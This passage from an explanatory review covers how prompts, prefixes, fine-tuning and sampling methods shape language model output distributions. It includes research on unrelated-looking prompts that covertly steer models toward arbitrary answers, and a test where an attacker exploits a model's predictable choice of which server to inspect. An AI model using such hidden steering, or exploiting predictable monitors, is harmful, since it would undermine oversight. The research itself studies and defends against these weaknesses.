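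Cheng and colleagues asked three small instruction-tuned models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a separate classifier. After each attempt, the user told the model the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models could reach every level of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The models often overshot in response to the feedback, following a story that was too formal with one that was too casual.

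Full control in this sense means only that each level turned up, within a tolerance of 0.1, for at least 90% of the openings, whether or not the user had asked for that level when it did. Qwen3-4B with examples also came close to the requested level, with a typical error of 0.09. But in a comparison of Qwen models without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guesses.

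Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing strings of a requested length and odd or even numbers, but poor at matching a requested level of formality. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is "fragile". Larger models did better on several tasks, so current frontier models may be easier to control than those tested. However, success in controlling one property is little evidence that a model can be controlled on another.

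### Prompts that seem unrelated to the goal

When a search can use any words, the best prompt it finds may have no visible connection with its effect. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for such prompts. They had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 system prompts about subjects such as tone, ritual and personas, then filtered out any that contained words connected with the task, such as "number" and "calculate" for mathematics. They tested the remaining prompts on a target model, had Qwen write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The four target models, which included Qwen3.5-27B itself, were assistants that follow a system prompt and had 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

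On Qwen3.5-27B, the unrelated prompts averaged 73.2% correct over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard, which openly optimizes prompts for the task, averaged 68.0%. Among seven standard prompts, such as an instruction to break the problem into simpler ones, the best averaged 60.1%. On the three smaller models, the unrelated prompts came close to the best alternative but didn't beat it.

The researchers also searched for prompts that would produce an arbitrary behaviour and compared them with a direct order such as "Always pick the first answer". The table shows how often the model complied in some of these tests.

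| Behaviour | Model | Direct order | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose option A (science questions, GPQA) | Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Choose option A (science questions, OpenBookQA) | Llama-3.2-1B | 35.2% | 81.5% |
| Give an even number (school maths) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| Give an even number (school maths) | Qwen3.5-27B | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Give a prime number (school maths) | Qwen3.5-27B | 65.7% | 15.4% |

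For option A, the unrelated prompt outperformed the direct order in ten of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. For even, prime and small numbers, it did so in only six of twelve, all on the two smallest models. The rates for primes were between 14% and 15% on all four models. That may be close to the share of primes among ordinary answers to these questions, in which case the prompts had almost no effect. The results don't include the rate for an unsteered model, which would show whether this is the case.

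It is also debatable how unrelated the prompts were. The search for option A used themes of primacy, which a reader could connect with choosing the first answer. An automatic comparison found that the prompts used for accuracy were about as far in meaning from the task descriptions as random text was. But every prompt also told the model to answer the question directly, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers used gibberish prompts that kept only the instructions about the form of the answer, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, compared with 54.4% with the readable unrelated prompts. Gibberish didn't work for option A, where compliance fell from 99.7% to 56.7%.

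The prompts transferred poorly between models. One that Batorski and colleagues had found for OLMo-3-7B on school maths gave that model 89.7% correct answers, but gave Qwen3.5-0.8B only 37.8%, compared with 53.2% using a prompt found for it. If a prompt worked through its meaning, one would expect it to help other models that understand the same language. Finding out what a prompt does to a model's distribution therefore requires sampling from that model, not just reading the prompt.

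### What a prefix can't change

Searching can reveal what some prompts do, but ruling out every prompt requires a proof. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi derived a limit on prompting from how attention works. An attention head computes a score for every token it can read, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their sum to get its weights.

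Suppose a head reading a recipe gives the words "salad", "oil" and "salt" weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix placed before the recipe adds its own term to the total but leaves the other scores as they were. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the three words are left with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "oil", and no choice of prefix can reverse their order. If a is the share of attention the prefix takes, the head's output changes from t to

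(1 − a) · t + a · s

where s depends only on the prefix. The content can affect how much of s the head adds, but not its direction. A longer prefix offers several directions to combine. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes how the head computes its scores, so it can make "oil" more important than "salad".

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers they trained. They used prefix-tuning, which supplies trainable vectors at every layer and is more powerful than any typed prompt. A model with one layer and one head had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did by attending to the smallest first. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning achieved 0%.

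Another small model had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two. It picked among them at random, because nothing in the input indicated which was wanted. A prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task from about 25% to between 90% and 98%. The prefix reweighted concepts, as examples do in larger models. With a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix couldn't teach the model to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs. On that task, a four-layer model scored 0% with a prefix and 92% with a LoRA update that had the same number of adjustable values.

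The proof holds strictly only for the first attention layer. The second layer reads outputs that the prefix has already altered, so its attention over the content can change, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning allows. The argument also doesn't necessarily cover instructions typed after the content, because the model computes the internal states for those instructions from the text before them. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits hold in large models, which have learned far more skills that a prompt could select or combine. Like the proof about steered internal states, this proof limits what happens inside the network, and that limit doesn't translate directly into a distance between output distributions.

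### When the weights have to change

Genewein and colleagues asked which target distributions a prompt can produce in an ideal predictor, one that has learned its training distribution perfectly and updates on a prompt by Bayes' rule. The guarantee that a long enough prompt will work for a single coin extends to any single task to which the training distribution gave some probability. There is no general guarantee if the target contains a task unlike anything in training, as with the digit-counting model, or if it is a mixture of tasks. In those cases, the weights may have to change.

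The coin-flip networks in the first section failed on an even mixture of a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin. Their training coins had biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, an ideal predictor trained on such coins assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. To illustrate the failure, the table compares this predictor's predictions with the target mixture's, first without a prompt and then with a prompt of three heads and three tails.

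| Flips seen after the prompt | Target | No prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Without a prompt, the predictor starts well but ends up too confident in heads. The balanced prompt nearly corrects the late prediction but makes the early one worse. A longer prompt would make the predictor respond even more slowly to new flips.

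The result depends on what the model learned in training. If the only training coins had been one with a bias of 1/3 and one with a bias of 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would have left both equally likely, preserving the mixture. Genewein and colleagues also proved that a universal predictor, an idealized model that considers every computable pattern, can be prompted to come as close as desired to any computable target, though the prompt may have to be very long. A language model is trained on text by many distinct kinds of author, so a prompt that fits two of them equally well might preserve a mixture of both. But nobody can write down the model's training distribution in the form the theorem needs, so a user can't work out from the theory whether a particular mixture is possible. Stating the wanted proportions in plain language relies on the model's ability to follow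 the request (see "Asking a model for a random draw").

The Bayesian account doesn't always hold for soft prompts, because their vectors lie outside the inputs the network was trained on. Even so, lengthening the soft prompts from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help with the mixture on the trained coin networks. Surprisingly, a soft prompt on an untrained transformer came close to optimal predictions for the same mixture, but the predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in the search.

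Changing the weights did work. Full fine-tuning made both trained networks predict the two-coin mixture optimally, and LoRA did the same for the transformer. Their predictions stayed optimal beyond 50 flips. But the tuned network loses some accuracy on the original range of coins, so anyone who still needs the old distribution has to keep a copy of the old weights.

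## Asking a model for a random draw

A user can also state the target distribution in the prompt and ask the model to sample from it, for example by telling it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the model follows the request, about 70% of separate conversations with this prompt will produce A. The target is exact and the answers are easy to count, so the gap between the model's output distribution and the target is easy to measure.

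Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran this test on GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model. They sent each prompt 200 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. The table compares how often the model gave its most common answer with how often it should have given that answer.

| Target | Share it should have | Share it had | TV to the target |
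|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1 or 5, equally often | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 98% | 0.48 |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 40% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5, equally often | 20% | 94% | 0.74 |

The instruction did affect the answers. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities in the 70/30 prompt, the model answered B instead of A all 200 times. When they asked for 1 or 5, it never answered 2, 3 or 4. It responded as if the prompt had asked which answer was most likely.

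TV can be low even when a model behaves this way. A model that always gives the most probable answer has a TV equal to the combined target probability of all the other answers. On a 70/30 target between A and B, its TV is only 0.30, even though it never produces B.

### Why temperature doesn't help

For a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, A's logit must exceed B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When the prompt asked GPT-4o for this split, the gap was 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. When the prompt didn't mention probabilities, the gap was 6.5 and A was about 670 times as likely, so asking for B 30% of the time made B much rarer.

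Temperature divides the gap, so a temperature of about 17 would restore the 70/30 ratio. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the model would still answer B only about once in 1,600 requests. For the target with five unequal options, the gap between the top two was more than 16, which would require a temperature of at least 56. If two answers should be equally likely, no finite temperature is high enough, because dividing a gap never reduces it to zero.

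In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried a wide range of temperatures on tuned Qwen3 models. Higher settings brought the samples somewhat closer to the target, but even at temperatures up to 10, statistical tests easily distinguished them from correct ones. At the highest settings, the models often failed to put the number in the requested format.

### Favourite numbers and positions

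The same problem appears in the simplest requests for randomness. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of requests, and only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of requests, and it called a coin flip heads 85% of the time. Its numbers between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55 and stayed between 0.27 and 0.76. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model favoured another number, answering 37 in 52% of requests.

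The most common answer differs in other tuned models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of requests. GPT-5.4 was much less predictable. Its most common answer, 73, came up 11% of the time, and it used 59 of the 100 numbers. But on five stated targets, its TV ranged from 0.13 to 0.50. Across the five newer models that Jang and colleagues tested, TV was above 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target.

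A broader test found similar failures. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven tuned models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the eleven models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 samples in one response, the median pass rate was 7%, about one distribution in 15. With this many samples, even a modest deviation from the target distribution can cause a model to fail, so the pass rates don't show how large the errors were.

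Some preferences depend on where an option appears in the prompt. Gu and colleagues asked tuned models to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models chose "up" most often. When the list was reordered to "up, down, left, right, fire", they favoured "left" and "right". The favourites included the third word both times. A preference for 42 or 7 may come from how often those numbers appear in ordinary text, but the words alone can't explain a preference that changes with their order.

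Models can also favor certain positions for the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models tended to make C the correct answer, although the prompt didn't ask for a random position. Zhao and colleagues asked for correct answers to be spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and still found strong position preferences.

An attacker can exploit such preferences. In another of Gu and colleagues' tests, a model had to choose one of four servers to inspect, and the prompt told it to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice. An attack succeeds if it targets a server the model doesn't inspect, which would happen 75% of the time if the model chose evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of 1,024 requests and server D in about 0.1%, so an attacker who always chose D would have succeeded 99.9% of the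 time.

### Base and tuned models

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions to see whether instruction tuning causes the failure. They used five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even choice among five numbers, and two uneven choices among five options. The table shows the average TV.

| Model family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
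| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave one of the target's most probable answers would average a TV of 0.54 on these five targets, and the tuned Qwen's scores match that behaviour on all of them. The tuned Llama was less consistent. On the 70/30 target its TV was 0.02, better than its base version's 0.15.

Much of the base models' advantage seems to come from giving more varied answers, and less of it from following the target. A model that ignored the stated probabilities and chose evenly among the options would have an average TV of 0.18, slightly better than any of the base models. The base models did respond to the 70/30 instruction, with TVs of 0.03 to 0.15, against 0.20 for an even choice. But all three failed both uneven five-option targets by the researchers' standard, which counts a TV above 0.20 as a failure. On one of these targets,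 with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the base models scored 0.30 to 0.36, while an even choice would score 0.30.

The two kinds of model also received different prompts. Base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction, so Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples. The tuned models got only the request, in their usual chat format. To vary the amount of tuning while keeping the prompt the same, the researchers subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's weights and added a chosen fraction of the difference back to the base model.

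| Share of the tuning added | OLMo-2 (first tuning stage) | Qwen2.5 (all tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Sampling got worse as the share increased, and worse still when the researchers went past the released model. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison provided that tuning itself makes sampling worse.

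OLMo-2's developers released a version of the model from each stage of its training, and its random draws got worse at every stage. The base model had an average TV of 0.236. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, raised this to 0.321. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 0.411, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 0.442. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so these figures don't show how much any stage would raise TV on its own.

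Further training on non-instruction text had no such effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same base model trained further on a very large amount of code and other such text, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203. Jang and colleagues suggest that the usual rewards cause the problem, because when each answer is rewarded separately, a model scores highest by repeating its best answer.

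The probabilities inside the models show the same change. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, with written reasoning turned off, and recorded the probability of each digit as the first token. The tuned Qwen3-8B gave one digit 66% and another 31%, and the tuned OLMo3-7B gave the digit 3 69%. In the base versions of both models, every digit had between 5% and 14%. The TV from an even distribution was about 0.1 for both base models, compared with 0.77 for the tuned Qwen and 0.65 for the tuned OLMo.

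West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama-3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's tuned version gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were much more evenly spread, but 7 was still the most common, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, including among the base models.

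When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one response, the tuned models' overall frequencies became more even, but the numbers weren't independent. The tuned models most often wrote ten different numbers, which happens only about once in 650 truly random sequences of this kind. Three repeats are typical of such sequences, and were also the most common result from the base models.

The tuned models lost games because their moves were predictable. West and Potts had each model play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probabilities of the model's next move and choose the best reply. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

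### Prompts that try to correct the problem

Jang and colleagues then looked for a prompt that would make GPT-4o sample correctly. They tried seven corrections to the plain request, and in two other prompts they asked for a description of the distribution instead of a single draw. The table shows most of these prompts, with the average over the same five targets in the last column.

| Prompt | Fair coin | 70/30 choice | Average TV |
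|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past answers | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Warning about the bias | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Twenty examples in the right proportions | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Explicit sampling procedure | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| List of 20 samples | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Written probabilities | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

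The other two corrections, an apology for unclear instructions and a third-person description of the bias, averaged 0.48 and 0.50. A few corrections helped with one target, but none worked across all the targets. The warning about bias brought the 70/30 choice closer to its target but moved the two uneven five-option choices further from theirs.

Each request starts from the same prompt, and the model has no access to its answers in other conversations, so it can't choose B to make up for too many A's. If it answers immediately, the proportions will be right only if the next-token probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A description of past answers or a set of examples can change which answer is most likely without bringing the probabilities close to those values.

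The explicit procedure should in principle avoid this difficulty. The model was asked to place the options along a line from 0 to 1, with A from 0 to 0.7 and B from 0.7 to 1, then draw a random number u and give the option at that point. This produces the right proportions if u is evenly distributed. In the 70/30 task, however, GPT-4o's values of u averaged 0.46 and ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. Because none reached 0.7, the model answered A in all 200 responses, even though it followed the procedure correctly each time. On two of the five-option targets, it often failed to follow the procedure as well. Its answer matched its own u in only 38% of responses for the even target and 20% for one of the uneven ones.

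Reasoning models make similar mistakes. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning correctly gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of one tenth. The summary then describes running a random number generator, which the model didn't have, and settles on 3, but the final answer was 8. Across many requests, such answers were far from evenly distributed even though the reasoning described the distribution correctly.

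### Describing instead of sampling

The last two prompts in the table worked because they ask for a description of the distribution, which has a correct answer. The model can write "A: 0.7, B: 0.3" with near certainty every time, and ordinary software can then use those probabilities to make the draws. The TV of 0.03 for written probabilities is no more than chance would produce in 200 draws from the exact target.

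The lists of 20 are closer to descriptions of the target distribution than to samples from it. Jang and colleagues requested ten lists for each target, and the order of the items was almost the same every time. For the fair coin, the model alternated between heads and tails. When the researchers shortened the list to a single item, the original failure returned, with TVs of 0.30 to 0.60. With longer lists, the model could spread the right proportions across the items.

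In these tests the prompt already contained the target distribution, so describing it took little more than copying. For a better test, the researchers checked whether a model can describe a distribution that the user doesn't supply. They used survey simulation, in which a language model answers opinion questions in place of people. They chose 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, each with a five-point answer scale, and compared GPT-4o's answers with the real results.

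In the standard method, the model answers each question 100 times, each time in the role of a person with a different combination of race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average total variation distance (TV) from the real results was 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model once per question for the percentage of people who would give each answer, without assigning it a role, the average TV fell to 0.22.

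Repeated requests help explain the difference. For each of 100 pairs of simulated person and question, the researchers asked the question 50 times. In 57 pairs the answer never changed. A real person might also be consistent, but people who share these six characteristics often disagree, and a model that gives all of them the same answer loses that variation. Choosing simulated people to match the actual respondents to each question didn't help, with a TV of 0.48.

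Even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were worst, they were more accurate than the simulated people's answers, with an average TV of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Three tuned open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also did better with descriptions than with the standard method. This accuracy may not carry over to populations that are rare in the training data, and checking it requires a real survey.

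Very small models can also fail at describing a distribution. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) had a tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters write out probabilities, and their median TV from the targets stated in the prompt was 0.71. When the prompt described a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Further training greatly reduced this error (see "Training the distribution into the model"). For open-ended requests, a user can ask for several possible answers with a probability for each (see "Asking a model for several answers with probabilities").

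### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person, so a description of the whole population isn't enough. For these, Jang and colleagues suggest changing the prompt at random between requests. They vary the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description, which gives 36 combinations. With the same number of requests, this reduced GPT-4o's average TV on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the order or the wording alone gave more than half of this improvement, and moving the description added almost nothing. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had little effect.

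This method produces a mixture. If a program picks prompt sᵢ with probability wᵢ, the answers follow

Σ wᵢ · p(x | sᵢ)

The resulting distribution may be one that no single prompt can produce, as with the mixture of two coins in the previous section. The results will vary even if the model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, because the program supplies the randomness.

Adding any variation to answers that hardly vary is likely to reduce the TV, so the improvement might have come from noise alone. To test this, the researchers checked whether the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans became more realistic. The correlation with the real gaps between the parties rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the direction of the gap was right for 76% of questions, up from 64%. Noise that affected everyone equally would have blurred these differences. Still, the method's TV remained well above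 the 0.22 that the model achieved by describing the answers.

### Giving the model a source of randomness

The explicit sampling procedure failed mainly because the number the model generated wasn't random. Gu and colleagues found that tuned models could carry out such procedures well when the prompt supplied the number. For example, given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly chose the fifth colour. When each prompt contained a new random number, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for choosing evenly among ten digits. Sampling from a bell curve required at least 8 billion parameters.

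Letting the model run code also works, but only if the code produces different numbers each time. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Gemini models wrote a correct call to Python's random number generator, but the answers still weren't random. The researchers suspect the system running the code restarted the generator from the same seed, or starting value, on every request. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved this when they followed the instruction, which the older Gemini 2.5 didn't always do. When a model had to make up its own seed, it favoured certain seeds.

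In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told tuned models to write a long random string first and then calculate their answer from it. For a choice with probabilities of 30% and 70%, this reduced GPT-4o's TV from 0.30 to 0.11. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to an ordinary random number generator on most targets. Jang and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step procedures can't fix sampling is therefore too strong.

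A string works better than a single number because small amounts of randomness in many characters add up. In their reasoning, the models often converted the characters to numeric codes, added the codes and took the remainder after division. Suppose a model chooses heads or tails by whether the sum is even or odd. If each character independently has an 80% chance of an odd code, a one-character string gives an 80/20 split. With n characters, the difference between the chances of an even and an odd sum is 0.6ⁿ in size. For ten characters this is 0.006, so the split is about 50.3 to 49.7. When a model asked for a single number picks 42 in 78% of requests, there are no other numbers to combine with it, so the bias remains.

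Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for independent characters. They also prove that a suitable hash function (a fixed rule for turning a string into a number) can tolerate some dependence between characters. In practice, the method can fail if the strings tend to start the same way and the model uses only the first character. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong.

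On DeepSeek-R1, the string method also beat prompts with up to 50 examples from the target distribution and a set of 50 paraphrased prompts with the options in random order. The paraphrases did well when all options were meant to be equally likely but worse on uneven targets. Shuffling the options cancels out a preference for a position but gives the model no information about how often to choose each option.

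The method also applies to open-ended requests, which give the model no list of options. For each request in a benchmark of this kind, Misaki and Akiba sampled eight answers from DeepSeek-R1. With the method, the average number of distinct answers rose from 4.7 to 6.2. Raising the temperature to 1 without it gave 5.6. The prompt stated no probabilities for the answers, so the result shows greater variety but not whether each kind of answer came up as often as it should.

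## Asking a model for several answers with probabilities

In most of the tests above, the prompt listed the possible answers, so a model could describe a distribution by copying or adjusting what it had read. A request for a joke or a research idea has no such list, so the model has to supply both the answers and their probabilities. A program can then choose among the answers at random, using those probabilities.

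### The prompt and the draw

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a ready-made prompt that tells the model to write five possible responses to a request and give each a numerical probability. Suppose a user asks for a joke about coffee, and the model writes five jokes with probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. A program then picks one using the explicit sampling procedure from the previous section, but with a number from a real random number generator. If the number is 0.83, the program picks the fourth joke, because the first three probabilities add up to 0.80 and the first four to 0.95.

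A joke that isn't on the list cannot be drawn from it. Over many requests, the chance of getting a particular joke is the average probability the model writes for it, counting zero for every list that leaves it out. Users who want many different answers can skip the draw and keep all five.

Zhang and colleagues explain the design by imagining a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Such a model would repeat one joke every time it was asked for a joke, but if it was asked for five, a program could pick from its list with equal chances. If the list also included probabilities, the program could use them to reproduce an uneven distribution, such as the one the base model had before tuning. The researchers prove that this kind of reply can match the base model's distribution if the model writes the right probabilities, but they don't prove that a real model will do so.

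### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers. Zhang and colleagues asked a tuned model for a joke about cars five times and got the same one, about a fork in the road, each time. They trace the problem to the people who rate answers during tuning. Psychologists have found that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may reward typical answers even when unusual ones are just as good.

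The effect on the output distribution follows from the exponential tilt. Let u(x) be the real quality of an answer, and suppose that raters add a bonus for typicality, measured by the base model's log-probability:

r(x) = u(x) + λ · log p(x)

Putting this reward into the tilt gives

p(x)^(1 + λ/β) · exp(u(x)/β) / Z

The bonus therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose the four outputs in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, are equally good. If the exponent is 5, A's probability rises to 97%, and the combined probability of C and D falls from one in ten to about one in 24,000.

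To test for the bonus, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47, depending on which base model measured typicality. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't give the size of the exponent, because the test used the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

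The bias also can't be the only cause of the lost diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring how much the poems differed in meaning on a scale from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked plainly for poems, the model scored 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences. So about 70% of the loss happened before the model was trained on any comparisons between answers. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2's random draws also got worse at this early stage. With verbalized sampling, the final Llama model's poems scored about 30%.

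### What the probabilities add to a list

Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several answers and their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also tested asking only for a list of answers, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two requests. All the answers in this table came from tuned models.

| Test | One answer per request | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
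| Share of correct answers found, such as US states | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| KL divergence of die rolls from an even distribution | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Variety of jokes, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Variety of poems, same scale | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Variety of stories, same scale | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Maths score after training on the generated problems | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

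For short answers, dice and jokes, asking for a list without probabilities produced more than 90% of the improvement. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, where a list alone did little, but the benefit depended on the model. On the automatic measure of diversity, GPT-4.1's poems scored 10.6% with either a plain request or a list, and 15.2% with probabilities. Poems by the reasoning model o3 scored 13.2% with a plain request, 26.8% with a list and 26.0% with probabilities.

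In all of these tests, the researchers counted every listed answer equally and ignored the probabilities the model wrote. Any advantage over a plain list must therefore come from how asking for probabilities changes what the model writes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that lists work well. A prompt asking for as many valid answers as the model could give produced a more diverse set than prompts asking for only one or two at a time. They score the result by adding up the quality of the distinct answers and dividing by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. This measure rewards a wide range of good answers but doesn't depend on how often each one should appear. Written probabilities could help someone who wants some answers to come up more often than others, but the study doesn't measure that.

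The choice of model can matter too. Liu and colleagues compared 18 open models on real user requests, with 50 answers per request. The best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have scored 33.0%, and a program trained to predict that choice scored 26.3%.

Asking for probabilities can lower quality. A judge model's scores for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, though its scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7. Larger models generally gained more diversity than small ones and lost less quality. Longer lists increased diversity but made the individual answers worse, so Zhang and colleagues usually asked for only five at a time. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell only from 98.2% to 97.5%.

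### Asking for unlikely answers

A second version of the prompt tells the model to choose only answers with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10. *PRISM* (2026) points out that a collapsed model keeps returning to the same solutions, so repeated sampling seldom finds rare but better ones. Asking directly for unlikely answers could avoid many of these repeats.

In the four-output example, a limit of 0.10 rules out A and B. A model that accurately reported its original probabilities would list C with 0.08 and D with 0.02, and rescaling would give the conditioned target of 0.80 and 0.20. One request would then replace ten draws. This works because the wanted outputs happen to be the unlikely ones. But the limit selects all rare answers, including bad ones, so a user who wants a particular kind of rare output still has to describe it in the prompt or filter the results.

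Zhang and colleagues tested limits from 0.9 down to 0.001 on jokes, poems and stories by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower limits generally gave more diverse writing. On questions with a fixed set of answers, a moderate limit worked best. GPT-4.1 found the largest share of the correct answers at a limit of about 0.1 and a slightly smaller share at 0.01. Below 0.01, the models often returned nothing. The share of returned answers that were correct also tended to fall as the limit got lower.

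For longer texts, the probability limit can't be taken literally. If each token of a 200-token story has a probability of one half, the whole story has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Every story is far below 0.001, so the limit would exclude nothing. Models seem to respond to a lower limit by writing something less typical. The limit can therefore be used to control variety, but a limit of 0.01 doesn't produce stories ten times as rare as a limit of 0.1 does.

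### What a written probability measures

The sampler uses the model's next-token probabilities, but these don't appear in the text the model writes. The model generates a written probability such as "0.35" one token at a time, just as it generated the joke before it. Nothing in this process looks up the joke's actual probability or makes the written number match it. GPT-4o, for example, wrote nearly equal probabilities for heads and tails but answered heads in 85% of its simulated coin flips.

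Verbalized sampling depends on this mismatch. A model that produces the same car joke every time assigns that joke a probability near one. If its stated probability were accurate, the program would pick the same joke nearly every time, and the collapse would remain. The useful number is the probability the joke would have had before tuning, or its frequency in ordinary writing. The prompt calls for a probability "relative to the full distribution" but doesn't specify which distribution.

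Zhang and colleagues tested the written probabilities in one simple case. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name all the US states with probabilities, averaged the results over ten requests, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude, versus 0.44 for a list that gives every state equal probability. The written probabilities therefore contained information about which states people mention most. But name counts are only a rough guide to how a base model would answer, and the researchers describe the test as a proof of concept.

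The wording of the request for numbers made little difference. The researchers tried seven versions, including percentages, confidence scores and negative log-likelihoods, and none was clearly best for diversity. A model that could read its own probabilities would have to convert them differently for each version. It seems more likely that all seven prompts lead the model to take into account how typical each answer is.

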